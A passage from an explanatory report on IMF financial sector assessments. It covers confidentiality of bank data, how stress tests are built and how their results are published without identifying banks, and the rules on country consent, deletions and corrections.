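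When management decides that the Board needs a confidential fact, it expects the country to agree to share it. If the country refuses, management should not recommend that the Board act. A government waiting for a loan would have a lot to lose by refusing, but one that is only having its banks reviewed has less at stake, so the rule probably gives the IMF less leverage in an FSAP than in a lending programme.

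If the country agrees, staff can share confidential information with directors orally at a meeting or through the secure platform. For the most sensitive material, each director gets access to a uniquely identifiable encrypted document that they may not copy or share. Staff rarely put such information in an ordinary Board paper, and when they do, they can remove it before publication.

Some of the procedure for giving IMF directors confidential data remains informal. The IMF's *Executive Board Minutes 22/25-2* (2022) record a debate about requiring members to report their central banks' currency trades. Directors usually see such required data only as part of the staff's analysis. Staff explained that any director may ask for the exact figures, but that there is no established way of supplying them. In rare cases, countries had given the Board sensitive data themselves, either orally or in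 numbered documents at the meeting. One director, Ms Lim, wanted clear guidelines under which colleagues would need strong reasons to see confidential data. Staff had already answered in writing that any extra rules were for the directors to make. The debate was about data that members must report, so it does not settle whether a director could ask for one bank's figures from an FSAP.

### One bank's loan losses, step by step

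Suppose a supervisor has discovered that a large bank will lose twice as much on its loans as it has told its shareholders.

The supervisor may give the figure to the team if the authorities choose to share it and national law allows them to. The team leader must class it as strictly confidential. The economist who runs the bank stress test can then see it, but a colleague assessing insurance regulation cannot.

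The team may share a confidential figure with an IMF manager who directly oversees a team member and needs the figure to do that job. The Managing Director may see it too. The department head and the economist in charge of the country's Article IV consultation may see it only if the team leader and the supervisor agree. In a joint review, staff also share the figure with identified counterparts at the World Bank, under the same restrictions.

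Staff normally may not pass confidential information about individual institutions to the IMF's Executive Board. The IMF tells them to keep it out of the Financial System Stability Assessment (FSSA), the report that goes to the Board. If a bank is so large that directors could not judge the country's position without knowing about its losses, management can ask the national authorities to let directors see the loss figure securely.

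The IMF may not publish a confidential figure without the provider's consent, even if every director has read it. Staff also leave data on individual institutions out of published technical notes. If a newspaper obtains a confidential figure, the IMF does not normally treat it as public, so staff could still remove it from a report before publication.

If the bank itself had told the team about the losses, the protocol would not prevent staff from passing the figure to national authorities entitled to receive it, so the bank could not count on the IMF to keep it from the supervisor.

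### Leaks and mistakes

There appears to be no public record of a named bank's supervisory data leaking from an FSAP. That is encouraging after so many assessments, but a leak could have gone unreported. The protocol does not require the IMF to announce a leak, and anyone who traded on the data would have good reason to keep quiet.

FSAP documents have leaked, however. In October 2021 the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* reported that it had obtained 14 pages missing from the published version of Lebanon's FSSA. They included a finding that most Lebanese banks would not have enough liquidity in a crisis, according to L'Orient Today's *IMF removed more than a dozen pages of a 2017 assessment warning*. The New Arab's *Lebanon's central bank rebukes allegations that IMF removed information from 2016 report* noted that the central bank denied the IMF had removed information at the request of the bank's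 governor, and that Reuters could not verify the story at the time.

Later that month, Reuters saw the team's confidential aide-mémoire from April 2016. The central bank had reported large gross reserves. After excluding gold and subtracting what the bank owed to commercial banks, the total was minus $4.7 billion at the end of 2015, according to Arab News' *Before Lebanon's current financial crisis, central bank faced a $4.7 billion hole* (2021). Reuters did not identify its source. Both the IMF and the Lebanese authorities had the document, so either side could have leaked it.

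This was a clear breach of confidentiality, since neither side may publish an aide-mémoire. But the reported findings were about the central bank and the banks as a group, and they came out more than five years after the team wrote them. By then the banks had already shut depositors out of their accounts, so the leak could not start a run. The case is therefore little evidence of how well the IMF protects current data on a single bank.

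The IMF has also disclosed sensitive material by accident. In its 2024 review, the IMF counted seven cases since mid-2022 in which it had published parts of debt assessments that it should have deleted. Staff found no significant market reaction, though none of the disclosures contained bad news. The cases did not involve FSAP data, but if a bank's figures got into a Board paper, keeping them confidential would depend on the same kind of careful editing.

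Governments' worries about leaks are better documented than leaks themselves. The IMF's *Transparency Policy Review* (2013) surveyed officials and others and found concern in some regions, particularly the Middle East, about how the IMF treats confidential information. In the 2022 debate on currency data, a number of directors feared that a leak or data breach could undermine their authorities' policies. Staff replied that the IMF's computer defences have several layers, so an intruder who gets through one does not reach everything. They added that some central banks had security weaknesses of their own.

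Two years later the Board made the currency data compulsory anyway. According to the IMF's *Review of Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2024), directors called for great care with confidential information and generally favoured a secure electronic platform for members to send it.

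## Turning confidential data into findings that can be published

An FSAP team working with confidential data may have a result for every bank in a country, but the confidentiality rules normally keep those results out of the FSSA and anything the IMF publishes. The team has to write something useful to readers who cannot see the data, without letting them work out which bank is weak. This is hardest with bank solvency stress tests, which give each bank a number and compare it with a minimum.

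### From a scenario to a capital ratio

A stress test starts with a scenario, which describes several bad years in figures. The IMF's *Technical Note on Systemic Risk Analysis* (2026) for Austria uses two, both covering 2026 to 2028. Geopolitical conflict raises inflation and interest rates in one, while a recession lowers them in the other. In both, Austrian property prices fall by 32.9 per cent at the start and do not recover.

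The team then estimates how much each bank would lose on its loans. For any group of loans, it multiplies the amount owed by the share that will default and by the part of each defaulted loan that the bank will not get back. If a bank has lent 65 million, 12 per cent of that defaults and the bank recovers half of the defaulted amount, it loses 3.9 million. The team uses statistical models to estimate the default rate under the scenario. For loans to Austrian companies, it fitted its model to the country's credit register, with data going back to 2008. Property prices also affect losses, because they determine what a bank gets when it sells a defaulted borrower's building. The team adds losses on bonds, shares and other holdings that change in value with the market.

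Banks also keep earning money in a crisis, and interest is usually the largest part of it. The team works out when each bank's loans and deposits will switch to new interest rates, then applies the rates in the scenario. In Austria's geopolitical scenario, rates on floating-rate mortgages rise by 1.4 percentage points in the first year, while rates on households' instant-access deposits rise by only 0.3 points, so banks earn more interest at first. In the recession, the mortgage rates fall by 2.1 points over three years, but the deposit rates are already close to zero and can fall by only 0.3 points, so the banks' interest income shrinks.

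The last input is risk-weighted assets, the total of a bank's assets, each weighted by its risk. A loan to a company usually counts for more than a safe government bond of the same size. Defaults tend to raise this total, so a crisis can both reduce a bank's capital and increase the risk-weighted assets that the capital has to support.

Put together, the calculation is:

**Stressed capital ratio = (starting capital + income − losses − costs − taxes and dividends) ÷ risk-weighted assets after the shock**

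The team compares the result with a minimum level of capital. Under the international rules, the basic minimum is 4.5 per cent for the best-quality capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. The Austrian team added the extra requirement that supervisors set for each bank. It also used a second, higher threshold that includes buffers, the additional capital that banks build up for bad times. A bank's shortfall is how much more capital it would need to reach the threshold.

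### Four invented banks

Suppose a country has four banks. The smallest, Bank D, starts with capital of 4.8 million. Over three bad years it earns 3.0 million, spends 2.6 million on staff and other costs, loses the 3.9 million on loans from the example above and loses another 0.3 million on bonds. It pays no tax or dividends. That leaves 1.0 million of capital against risk-weighted assets of 50 million, a ratio of 2 per cent. The team does the same for the other three (amounts in millions):

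| Bank | Risk-weighted assets | Stressed ratio | Capital left | Capital needed at 4.5 per cent | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 10% | 50 | 22.5 | +27.5 |
| B | 300 | 9% | 27 | 13.5 | +13.5 |
| C | 150 | 8% | 12 | 6.75 | +5.25 |
| D | 50 | 2% | 1 | 2.25 | −1.25 |
| All four | 1,000 | 9.0% | 90 | 45 | +45 |

The system's ratio is 9.0 per cent, twice the minimum, and yet Bank D fails. Bank A's large surplus is no help, because its shareholders have no duty to rescue a competitor. (Some Austrian banks do have such a duty. Members of the Raiffeisen group of cooperative banks have each paid 0.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets into common funds, and the IMF team found that these appear sufficient to bring failing members back to the minimum.)

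A report that gave only the 9.0 per cent figure would be accurate, but its readers would not learn that any bank had failed. The team has good reason to say more, but doing so risks identifying a bank.

### How a published figure can give a bank away

Suppose the team writes that one bank with 5 per cent of the system's assets fails. Assume for simplicity that each bank's share of total assets equals its share of risk-weighted assets. Anyone can see from the banks' accounts that they hold 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of total assets. Only Bank D holds 5 per cent, so readers can tell that it is the bank that fails.

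The team could leave out the 5 per cent and publish the total shortfall of 1.25 million instead. The total alone does not show which bank failed. But a reader who already suspects Bank D can divide 1.25 by 50 and subtract the result, 2.5 per cent, from the 4.5 per cent minimum to get Bank D's exact ratio.

Averages for groups of banks can also reveal a single bank's result. Suppose the report gives a ratio of 9.4 per cent for the three larger banks and 9.0 per cent for all four. A reader can work out the capital for each group and subtract one from the other to estimate Bank D's ratio. Because the published figures are rounded, the estimate is a range, from about minus 0.6 to 3.4 per cent, but the whole range is below the minimum, so the reader knows that Bank D fails to meet it. If the team had rounded both figures to 9 per cent, the subtraction would not have shown whether Bank D met the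 minimum.

*Interpretation and Publication*, a section of the IMF and World Bank's handbook on these assessments, lists measures that describe a spread of results without naming any institution, such as the mean, the median, the lowest and highest results and the number of institutions in each tenth of the distribution. These measures work well for hundreds of banks, but when there are only four, the lowest result belongs to one bank and a tenth of the system is less than one bank. According to the handbook, banks may resist any disclosure that could identify them, but many countries publish summary results anyway.

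The protection therefore depends on how many banks fit the published description, and on what else readers know about those banks.

### Austria's results

The Austrian team tested about 310 banks, so it had plenty of room to hide the weak ones. Seven are "significant institutions", the larger banks that come under the European Central Bank's direct supervision. Another 303 are smaller banks, most of them local Raiffeisen cooperatives. The last is the Austrian subsidiary of the Italian bank UniCredit. The published note uses several kinds of disclosure control:

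| Method | What the IMF published |
|---|---|
| System total | In the geopolitical scenario, the capital ratio falls from 18.2 to 14.3 per cent |
| Groups of banks | It falls from 17.5 to 13.3 per cent for the larger banks and from 19.5 to 16.3 per cent for the smaller ones |
| Pooled count | Three small banks, with 0.36 per cent of assets between them, fall below the minimum |
| Range | In the recession scenario, one small bank fails, with "less than 0.2 percent" of assets |
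| Unnamed distribution | In September 2025, before any shock, the median ratio was 17.6 per cent for larger banks and 21.8 per cent for smaller ones |
| Omission | No stress test result for any named bank |

The team sensibly gave an exact share of assets for the three failing banks together but only an upper limit, 0.2 per cent, for the one that fails alone. Readers could have matched an exact figure for a single bank with its accounts, as with Bank D. The limit protects the bank's identity well. The smaller banks together hold about 28 per cent of assets, so at most about 140 of them could hold 0.2 per cent or more each, which leaves over 150 that fit the description.

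The larger banks are easier to identify. In each scenario, twelve banks either use some of their buffers while staying above the minimum or fall below it, and three of the twelve are among the seven significant institutions. In the geopolitical scenario, the twelve hold 9.5 per cent of assets. The note also names the two largest banks, Erste Group Bank and Raiffeisen Bank International, and puts their joint share at 44 per cent. Their accounts show that each is too big to be one of the twelve. The three must therefore be among the other five significant institutions, so a reader who picked one of those at random would have a three in five chance of being right. Identifying these banks matters less than identifying a failing bank, because buffers exist to be used. Still, the team published the count of three and the size of the largest banks separately, and a reader can combine these seemingly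 harmless figures to narrow down which banks are involved.

### A closer call in Italy

The IMF's team for Italy had a sample of only 31 banks. According to the *Technical Note on Systemic Risk Analysis and Stress Testing* (2026), four of them would fall below the minimum in the geopolitical scenario: three smaller banks and "one foreign subsidiary". Notes under two charts in the liquidity chapter, which uses the same sample, show that the sample includes just two subsidiaries of large foreign banks, so a reader can narrow the failing subsidiary down to those two. Their managers may be able to identify it. If one bank's own tests show that it would pass easily, its managers can guess that the other fails.

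The team took care to limit what readers could infer from the size of the four banks that fail. It grouped them with three more that meet the minimum but not a buffer requirement, and reported that the seven together hold 9 per cent of the system's assets. A share for the four alone might have let readers identify the foreign subsidiary among them by its size. But the team weakened this protection by disclosing that one of the four was a foreign subsidiary.

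These words are useful because a foreign parent might rescue its subsidiary, and the Italian authorities would need to talk to the parent's supervisors. But the authorities already have the bank's name, and "four banks" would have been enough for most other readers. The result is also hypothetical. It means that the bank would be short of capital after an unusually bad few years, not that it is in trouble now. The harm is probably small in calm times, but in a panic depositors might think the bank is already in trouble.

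### Why the reports do not name banks

Some authorities publish results bank by bank. In 2009 the US authorities released results for 19 named banks and announced that ten of them together needed another $74.6 billion of capital. Britain's supervisor at the time, the Financial Services Authority, published details of its tests but kept individual banks' results secret, as the trade publication Risk.net reported in *FSA stress test results will not be disclosed*.

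The IMF has a weaker case for naming banks than the American authorities had. A national supervisor that names a weak bank can also order it to raise capital. An FSAP team can only give advice, so if it named a weak bank, it could start a run and have no power to make the bank fix its problem. *IMF Financial Surveillance* (Lamdany, Takagi and colleagues, 2018), an evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, noted that people generally want the IMF to be a "ruthless truth-teller", but that on financial matters it must take care not to set off the risks it identifies.

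The IMF distinguishes a supervisor's test of a single bank, which the bank passes or fails, from its own tests of a whole system, which include the ways banks can damage each other. A reader of a system-wide test mostly needs to know how much of the system is weak and why, rather than which banks are weak. This argument works for small banks like Bank D, but it is less convincing for a bank with a third of a country's deposits, because its failure would be a problem for the whole system.

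### What the authorities, the Board and the public receive

If the four invented banks were real, the readers of an FSAP would learn quite different things about them:

| Reader | What they could learn |
|---|---|
| The authorities | All four ratios, Bank D's shortfall and the loans that caused it |
| The Executive Board | The system's ratio of 9.0 per cent, a general statement that a small part of the system is weak, and the team's advice |
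| The public | Much the same as the Board, if the country agrees to publication, possibly with some text removed |

The authorities supplied the data, so they can receive results for each bank. This gives the most detailed results to the people who can act on them, since only the supervisor can make Bank D raise capital.

Directors always see the full FSSA, but what they learn about individual banks is much closer to what the public learns than to what the authorities know. The public can sometimes learn as much about methods as Directors do, or more. Technical notes are not Board documents, but the published technical material on Austria runs to more than a hundred pages and includes the equations and the size of the shocks.

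### What an outsider can check

Quite a lot of the arithmetic is open to inspection. The IMF broke down Austria's geopolitical result into parts, each as a percentage of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2024:

| Component | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Starting capital ratio | 18.2 |
| Net interest income | +11.1 |
| Fees and commissions | +4.0 |
| Market losses | −1.1 |
| Loan losses | −5.9 |
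| Other expenses | −10.4 |
| Taxes and dividends | −0.9 |
| Growth in risk-weighted assets | −0.7 |
| Final capital ratio | 14.3 |

The column adds up, as do the equivalent figures for the recession, which end at 13.6 per cent, and for the baseline (the forecast without a crisis), which end at 21.5 per cent. A reader can also compare the scenarios. Loan losses subtract 1.7 percentage points in the baseline and 5.9 in the geopolitical scenario. The difference of 4.2 points matches the 420 basis points given in the team's text. The results for larger and smaller banks are consistent with the total if the larger banks hold about two-thirds of the risk-weighted assets.

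This kind of checking can catch mistakes. In the main text on Austria, the baseline comes from the IMF's spring 2026 forecasts, as they stood in March, but the note under a chart of the scenarios cites the October 2025 forecasts. The difference may not matter much to the result, since the crisis scenarios are far more severe than either forecast. But a reader could not have noticed it if the IMF had published only its conclusion.

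Outsiders can also see how much a result depends on an assumption. In the IMF's geopolitical scenario for Italy, the total capital ratio, which counts some kinds of capital besides shareholders' money, falls to 16.5 per cent by the end of 2027. The team assumed that banks making losses or short of capital would stop paying dividends. Lower dividends than in the baseline add 4.3 percentage points to the final ratio, which would be about 12.2 per cent if banks paid the same dividends as in the baseline. The assumption is reasonable, because supervisors can restrict dividends and banks with losses have little to distribute, but it means that part of the system's resilience comes at shareholders' expense.

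None of this shows that the inputs are right. An outsider cannot check the default rates on each Austrian bank's loans, the dates when those loans will switch to a new interest rate, or whether three small banks fail rather than six. If the team had made an error in one small bank's data, the published totals would still add up. The number of failing banks, which is probably what most readers want to know, is therefore harder to verify than the system's ratio.

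Readers can only partly check some judgements, because they can see what the team did but cannot measure the effect on each bank. In Austria's two crisis scenarios, the team cut trading income by 25 per cent and fee income by 20 per cent, and described the fee cut as a simple assumption. In Italy, the team lacked detailed data on hedges, the contracts that protect banks against market losses. It therefore compared its estimates with those from the 2025 euro area review and, where its own were higher, reduced them by up to half. A specialist could dispute that method but would need the banks' hedging records to improve on it.

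Comparison with a separate test offers some reassurance about the IMF's results. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, tested Italy's six largest banks in 2025 and found that their ratio of best-quality capital would fall by 2.5 percentage points, from 15.1 to 12.6 per cent. In the IMF's geopolitical scenario, the ratio for Italy's larger banks falls by 3.0 percentage points, from 15.9 to 12.9 per cent. The two tests used different scenarios, dates and samples, so the agreement could be partly luck. The comparison also provides no check on smaller banks, which account for three of the four that fail the IMF's test.

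### Who can influence the findings

Because so much depends on trust in the team, it matters whether the authorities can pressure the team. In its 2026 guidance, the IMF forbids staff to negotiate their reports with the authorities or executive directors. Staff may not share all or part of a draft report such as the FSSA, and whether the authorities plan to publish the report should not affect how candid it is.

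Staff have to discuss all major issues with the authorities before the report comes out, and show them the passage that describes their views so that they can confirm it is accurate. The authorities can argue about the findings and publish a statement alongside the report if they disagree with it, but they cannot edit the text.

The ban does not apply to aide-mémoires, technical notes or detailed assessment reports, which staff may share in draft. Sharing drafts lets the supervisor correct findings that rest on outdated or incomplete data. Suppose Bank D raised 2 million of new capital just after the team's data ended. Its stressed capital would be 3 million and its ratio 6 per cent, so it would pass. The supervisor would know about the new capital, but the team might not. Without the supervisor's comments, the team could report a failure that the bank had already prevented.

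But a supervisor could also object that the team's loss estimates for Bank D were too harsh. If the team lowered them by 1.25 million, Bank D would just reach the 4.5 per cent minimum, and the finding would change from "one bank fails" to "all banks pass". The system's ratio would rise only from 9.0 to about 9.1 per cent, which no outsider would find suspicious. The new result would then go into the FSSA, even though the authorities had never seen a draft of it. Sharing the supporting papers therefore gives the authorities another way to influence the findings, and outsiders could tell little from the published figures about whether they had used it.

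The authorities can affect the results even before there is a draft. Austria's central bank advised the team not to rely entirely on mid-year figures, because they vary with the seasons. The team used balance sheets from the end of 2024, with capital ratios, interest income and some other figures updated to September 2025. It also ran the solvency test on the central bank's model, using its own estimates as inputs. It checked the results for the larger banks against IMF models, and the Austrian model's results were more cautious. This is some evidence that the authorities' involvement did not make the banks look stronger than they were.

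The Austrian team's footnotes disclose the advice about data, so readers can judge whether it was sound. Readers can seldom do the same for comments on a draft, because technical notes do not normally list the changes a team made in response. Staff can reject a comment, and a team that changed a loss estimate without a good reason would have to defend the change to colleagues who review the work. However, many of those colleagues may not see the strictly confidential figures for individual banks. The ban on negotiation therefore protects the wording of the FSSA better than it protects the calculations behind it.

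## Obtaining the country's consent to publish

The public can read an FSSA only if the country agrees, because of how the IMF interprets its treaty.

### Why the IMF has to ask

The IMF has interpreted Article XII, Section 8 of its treaty as requiring a country's consent before it publishes its views on that country. Section 8 makes one exception, which lets the IMF decide by a 70 percent majority of the total voting power to publish a report to a member about economic conditions that directly tend to cause a serious imbalance in payments between countries. Weak banks would not meet this test, though the collapse of a large financial centre might. Members with just over 30 percent of the votes, which depend mostly on the size of a country's economy, could block publication.

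According to its 2026 guidance, the IMF has never tried to use this power. The guidance gives no reason, but a likely one is that using the power would make other governments more careful about what they told the next team.

In its 2024 review, the IMF compared itself with similar international lenders and found that only its own legal framework requires a country's consent to publish reports about that country. It attributed the difference to its unusual mandate. The IMF is supposed to be both a trusted adviser that governments can tell about their problems and a public watchdog that warns others about those problems.

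### How silence came to count as consent

For the programme's first decade, publishing an FSSA was voluntary. In 2009 the Board made it "voluntary but presumed", meaning that the IMF still needs the country's consent but encourages every country to give it. That year the Board also adopted the general principle that the IMF would disclose documents promptly unless there were "strong and specific reasons" against it.

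The IMF usually obtains consent by non-objection: it treats a country as having agreed unless the country objects or asks for more time before a set deadline. The IMF acknowledged in 2024 that this had worked poorly under the old rules. The policy did not make clear when staff could treat silence as consent, so they tended to wait for an explicit yes. A country that asked for more time had no firm deadline and could delay its report indefinitely. After 28 days the IMF would issue a public notice, but the country still did not have to decide. Requests to change the text seldom caused long delays. Among the economic and lending reports that took more than 28 days to come out in 2018–22, about nine in ten had no such requests outstanding at the 28-day mark.

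In November 2024 the Board set deadlines of 14 and 28 days, after which a country's silence counts as consent. It also decided that the IMF should tell the public promptly when a country refuses consent. The binding rules are in the IMF's *2025 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy*, which despite its title is the Board's decision as amended in November 2024. In July 2026 new guidance for staff replaced a note from 2014.

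Some directors objected that announcing in a press release whether a country intended to publish its report was inconsistent with voluntary publication. They had a point, since a country can still keep its report private, but the public will know that it chose to, and investors may read that as bad news. But the announcement reveals none of the findings, and without it the public might not know that a report existed. Other directors wanted looser deadlines for countries that have to translate a report or get approval at home.

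### A Board meeting on 1 March

Suppose the Board discusses a country's FSSA on Monday 1 March. If the country did not object before the meeting ended, the IMF would treat this as consent and publish the report promptly. If the country instead asks for more time, the first deadline is 15 March, 14 days after the meeting, and the second is 29 March.

The IMF's *Transparency Policy Information Sheet for Country Authorities*, a three-page summary for governments, explains what happens next. It depends on whether the country has opted out of consent by non-objection:

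| Date | What the country does | Result under non-objection | Result if the country has opted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 15 March | Stays silent | The IMF publishes the FSSA | The IMF does not publish the FSSA, and announces that the country has not decided |
| By 15 March | Objects | The IMF does not publish the FSSA, and announces the refusal | Same |
| By 15 March | Asks for more time | The deadline moves to 29 March | The IMF announces that the country has not decided |
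| By 29 March | Stays silent | The IMF publishes the FSSA | The FSSA remains unpublished |
| By 29 March | Objects | The IMF does not publish the FSSA, and announces the refusal | Same |

(If a country that has opted out still has requests for changes pending on 15 March, the IMF waits until 29 March before it announces that the country has not decided.)

The announcement is called a factual statement. The IMF uses standard wording and does not have to consult the country first. If the country refuses consent, the statement gives the date on which the Board considered the report and adds that the authorities "have not consented to the publication of the staff report". The IMF keeps the statement on its web page for the country until the report comes out.

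The Board's decision and the guidance differ on when the IMF issues the factual statement if a country asks for a second extension and then objects. Suppose the country objects on 20 March. Under the decision, the IMF issues the statement when the 28-day period ends, around 29 March. Under the guidance, staff issue it as soon as they receive the objection. Staff work from the guidance, so the public would probably learn of the refusal on 20 March.

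A missed deadline may not be final either. In 2024 the IMF said its practice was to let countries withdraw consent at any time before publication, and the 2026 guidance still provides for a factual statement if a country objects "at any time". Clearing and publishing the files typically takes up to two business days. A country that stayed silent on 15 March might therefore be able to stop publication by objecting on the 16th.

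A country's requests for changes can also delay a report, because the IMF settles them before publishing. The country must request changes by 29 March, but the rules set no deadline for resolving a dispute about them.

A country that refuses consent may change its mind at any time. If it consents more than 90 days after the Board meeting, the IMF publishes the report but does not list it among the new items on its website, so that readers do not mistake old findings for new ones.

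The IMF should issue the press release about the Board meeting sooner, within two business days, which in this example means by Wednesday 3 March. A country that had already agreed to publish its FSSA could ask for up to seven days so that the two documents could come out together. The country in this example has not decided, so the IMF would state in the press release that the authorities need more time. The country can also object to the press release, and the IMF then issues a factual statement instead.

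If the Board discusses the FSSA together with the Article IV report, as it usually does, one press release covers both, and staff should include a brief paragraph in it on the FSAP's findings. The public can therefore read a short summary of the findings even if the country refuses to publish its FSSA, as long as it accepts the press release.

### The 27 countries that have opted out

Any member can notify the IMF in writing that it is opting out of consent by non-objection. The opt-out applies to all IMF reports on that country, including FSSAs, and the IMF then needs explicit consent to publish each one.

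*Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (Mandel, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 members that had opted out as of March 2026: Bahrain, Brazil, Bulgaria, Cabo Verde, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Egypt, Guyana, Haiti, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, the Maldives, Nicaragua, Oman, Panama, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Suriname, Syria, Timor-Leste, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkmenistan, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan and Yemen.

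Only three of the 27, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, must have regular stability assessments. For the other 44 of the 47 jurisdictions on the required list, the IMF publishes the assessment if the jurisdiction does not respond. Twelve of the 27 are in the Middle East or Egypt, which fits the concern about confidentiality that the IMF found in the region in 2013.

The number was also 27 when the IMF reviewed the policy in 2024, so the new deadlines do not seem to have pushed many countries into opting out. The 27 can still leave a report unpublished indefinitely without ever refusing, as any country could under the old rules, but the IMF now announces within 14 or 28 days that the country has not decided. In 2024, a few directors wanted to abolish the opt-out, while a few others insisted on keeping it.

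### What the authorities can have deleted

A country willing to publish may still want some text removed. The IMF allows deletions on two grounds, each with its own tests.

The first ground is that the material is **highly market-sensitive**. It must be non-public, relevant to markets in the near term, and specific enough to create a clear risk of a disruptive market reaction. The IMF mostly means views on exchange rates, interest rates, the financial sector and a government's ability to pay its debts.

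The second is **premature disclosure of policy plans**. Again, the material must not be public. It must give operational details of a policy the authorities intend to carry out, and releasing it must in itself seriously undermine their ability to carry out that policy. The IMF expects to approve such deletions only rarely.

Political embarrassment is not a ground for deletion. The IMF argued in 2024 that political sensitivity is too subjective to judge, so allowing such deletions would invite governments to negotiate over the text. For the same reason, it refuses to soften a passage even when the problem seems to be the wording rather than the substance.

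Some invented sentences show how the tests might work in an FSSA:

| Sentence | Could the authorities have it deleted? |
|---|---|
| "The supervisor will close two mid-sized banks on the last Friday in April." | Yes. Depositors would rush to withdraw their money before the closure |
| "The central bank has secretly lent half its dollar reserves to commercial banks." | Probably. It is specific, unknown to the public and alarming |
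| "In the recession scenario, several banks would run short of dollars within a week." | Probably not. Staff analysis seldom qualifies, though very sensitive parts of a crisis scenario occasionally have |
| "Banks should hold more capital against property loans." | No. It is a general recommendation |
| "Ministers have repeatedly overruled the bank supervisor." | No, unless it would also disrupt markets. Embarrassment is not enough |

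The third sentence resembles a finding that the IMF did publish about the euro area in 2025.

Even when a passage qualifies for deletion, staff should remove as little as possible. They may rephrase the surrounding text slightly if that keeps more of the meaning, but they should not delete large portions, such as whole boxes or appendices. The Board's version does not change, and the Board receives a marked-up copy with the reason for each deletion.

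The public gets much less information about deletions. The IMF prints a standard notice on its reports that its policy allows the deletion of market-sensitive information and of policy plans that it is too early to disclose. The same notice appears on the 2026 guidance, so readers cannot tell from it whether the IMF has removed anything from a particular report.

Other countries can ask for deletions too. If an FSSA on Austria discussed the troubles of an Italian parent bank, Italy could ask the IMF to remove the passage. The passage would have to meet the usual tests for deletion, and Austria would have to agree. Deletions from Article IV reports do not require the reviewed country's agreement, so Italy could get the passage removed more easily if it appeared in one of those.

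### Other changes to the text

Deletions keep accurate information from the public. The IMF also allows three other kinds of change, each for a different purpose:

| Change | Purpose | Effect on the Board's version | Deadline in the 1 March example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | To withhold material that meets one of the two sets of tests | None | Normally 8 March; 29 March at the latest |
| Correction | To fix an error or a misleading sentence | Staff correct it too | The same, with stricter tests after the meeting |
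| Added authorities' views | To fill a gap in the account of what the authorities think | Staff add them there too | The Board must have them by Thursday 25 February |
| Removal of confidential information | To keep a promise of secrecy | The Board may already have read it | Before publication |

(The normal deadline for deletions and corrections is 8 March or 21 days after staff sent the report to the Board, whichever is later. The IMF prefers to receive both at least two business days before the meeting.)

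**Corrections** cover typing errors, factual mistakes, misdescriptions of the authorities' views and sentences that a reader could plausibly misunderstand. After the Board meeting, staff can fix typing errors and factual mistakes. They can fix misdescribed views and unclear sentences only if someone raised the problem before the meeting ended or if leaving it in would undermine the value of the report. Staff may not use a correction to change their own views, improve the presentation or persuade a country to publish.

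They also may not use one to update the data. If the supervisor in the earlier example mentioned Bank D's new capital only after the FSSA had gone to the Board, staff could not correct the stress test result, because the figures were right for the date they described. The country's representative could still tell the Board about the new capital in a statement. The authorities therefore have a strong reason to read the draft technical notes carefully while staff can still take new facts into account.

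Since the 2024 reform, the authorities can have their **views added** on a main issue or recommendation if the report discusses it but leaves out what they thought. The indicative limit is 30 to 40 words per topic, and the authorities may use only information that both sides had during their discussions. Many directors wanted more flexibility, but staff feared that without limits, officials could keep raising new arguments after the report was finished and the consultation would never end.

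The IMF usually removes **confidential information** under its deletion rules. Information that does not meet the tests in those rules, for instance because it would neither move markets nor reveal a plan, can still be removed if it is not public and the Managing Director approves. When staff have included it by mistake, the authorities must show that they provided it in confidence, and staff must confirm the mistake. These conditions make it harder for a government to declare an embarrassing fact confidential after seeing it in the report.

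Once a report is public, the IMF changes it only in exceptional cases, not to correct ordinary factual errors. Exceptional cases include those where the published version differs materially from the one the Board considered, or where part of the report poses a significant legal, reputational or operational risk to the IMF.

### Who settles disputes

The staff who wrote the report handle a request first, and the IMF's Strategy, Policy, and Review Department must approve any change. If staff refuse a deletion, they should explain why to the authorities, who can then take the matter to management. If a serious disagreement remains, the Managing Director or the country's representative on the Board can refer it to the full Board.

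Until May 2025 this procedure applied only to deletions and to changes in some press releases, even though disputes were often about corrections. It now covers every kind of change. No dispute had reached the Board by the 2024 review. Management and the Board must apply the same rules as staff, so a government cannot use an appeal to get a deletion on political grounds.

A country might also ask for so many deletions that the remaining text would mislead. If the Managing Director believes that publishing the shortened report would undermine the IMF's overall assessment and credibility, she must recommend that the Board not publish it. This protects readers from a report with all the bad news removed, but it gives a government a reason to limit its deletions only if that government wants something published.

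### Technical notes and other supporting papers

These rules cover the FSSA but not most of the papers behind it:

| Document | Who has to agree to publication | Can silence count as consent? | Must the IMF announce non-publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSSA | The country | Yes, unless it has opted out | Yes |
| Technical note | The country and IMF management | No | No |
| Detailed assessment report | The country and IMF management | No | No |
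| Aide-mémoire | Neither side may publish it | No | No |

The country can therefore publish its FSSA but withhold the technical note on stress testing, and the IMF does not have to tell anyone that the note was withheld. A reader would then see the conclusion but could check little of the reasoning behind it.

The deletion rules are also looser for technical notes and detailed assessments. The IMF asks staff to limit changes to these papers, using its rules for technical assistance reports as a guide, and to add a general disclaimer that specific information may have been removed.

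One safeguard against selective publication applies when a team formally grades a country against an international standard. The team also writes a short summary for the Board, called a Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes. A country that publishes the FSSA must also publish this summary, though it can publish the summary without the FSSA. It may still keep the detailed assessment behind the grades private.

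The World Bank's own report, the Financial Sector Assessment, is released under the Bank's disclosure rules, not the IMF's policy. The IMF's comparison with other lenders suggests that no treaty provision requires the Bank to get the country's consent, though the Bank may still ask for it as a matter of policy. The IMF needs the World Bank's authorisation to publish any document the two institutions write together.

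### When the country wants a loan

If the same country also asks the IMF for a loan, it can still formally refuse to let the IMF publish the staff report on its request. But the Managing Director will generally not recommend that the Board approve the loan unless the country explicitly consents to publication. The country should give this consent before the report goes to the Board, normally in its letter requesting the loan.

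The same applies to the later reviews a borrower must pass during the programme. If a country consents, gets its loan and then withdraws its consent, management will generally not recommend any further reviews or new loans while the earlier report remains unpublished. The rule for certain poverty-reduction papers from low-income countries is stricter, because it omits the word "generally". Borrowers can also delete less. They cannot remove a loan's conditions unless the information is sensitive enough to have gone in a confidential side letter.

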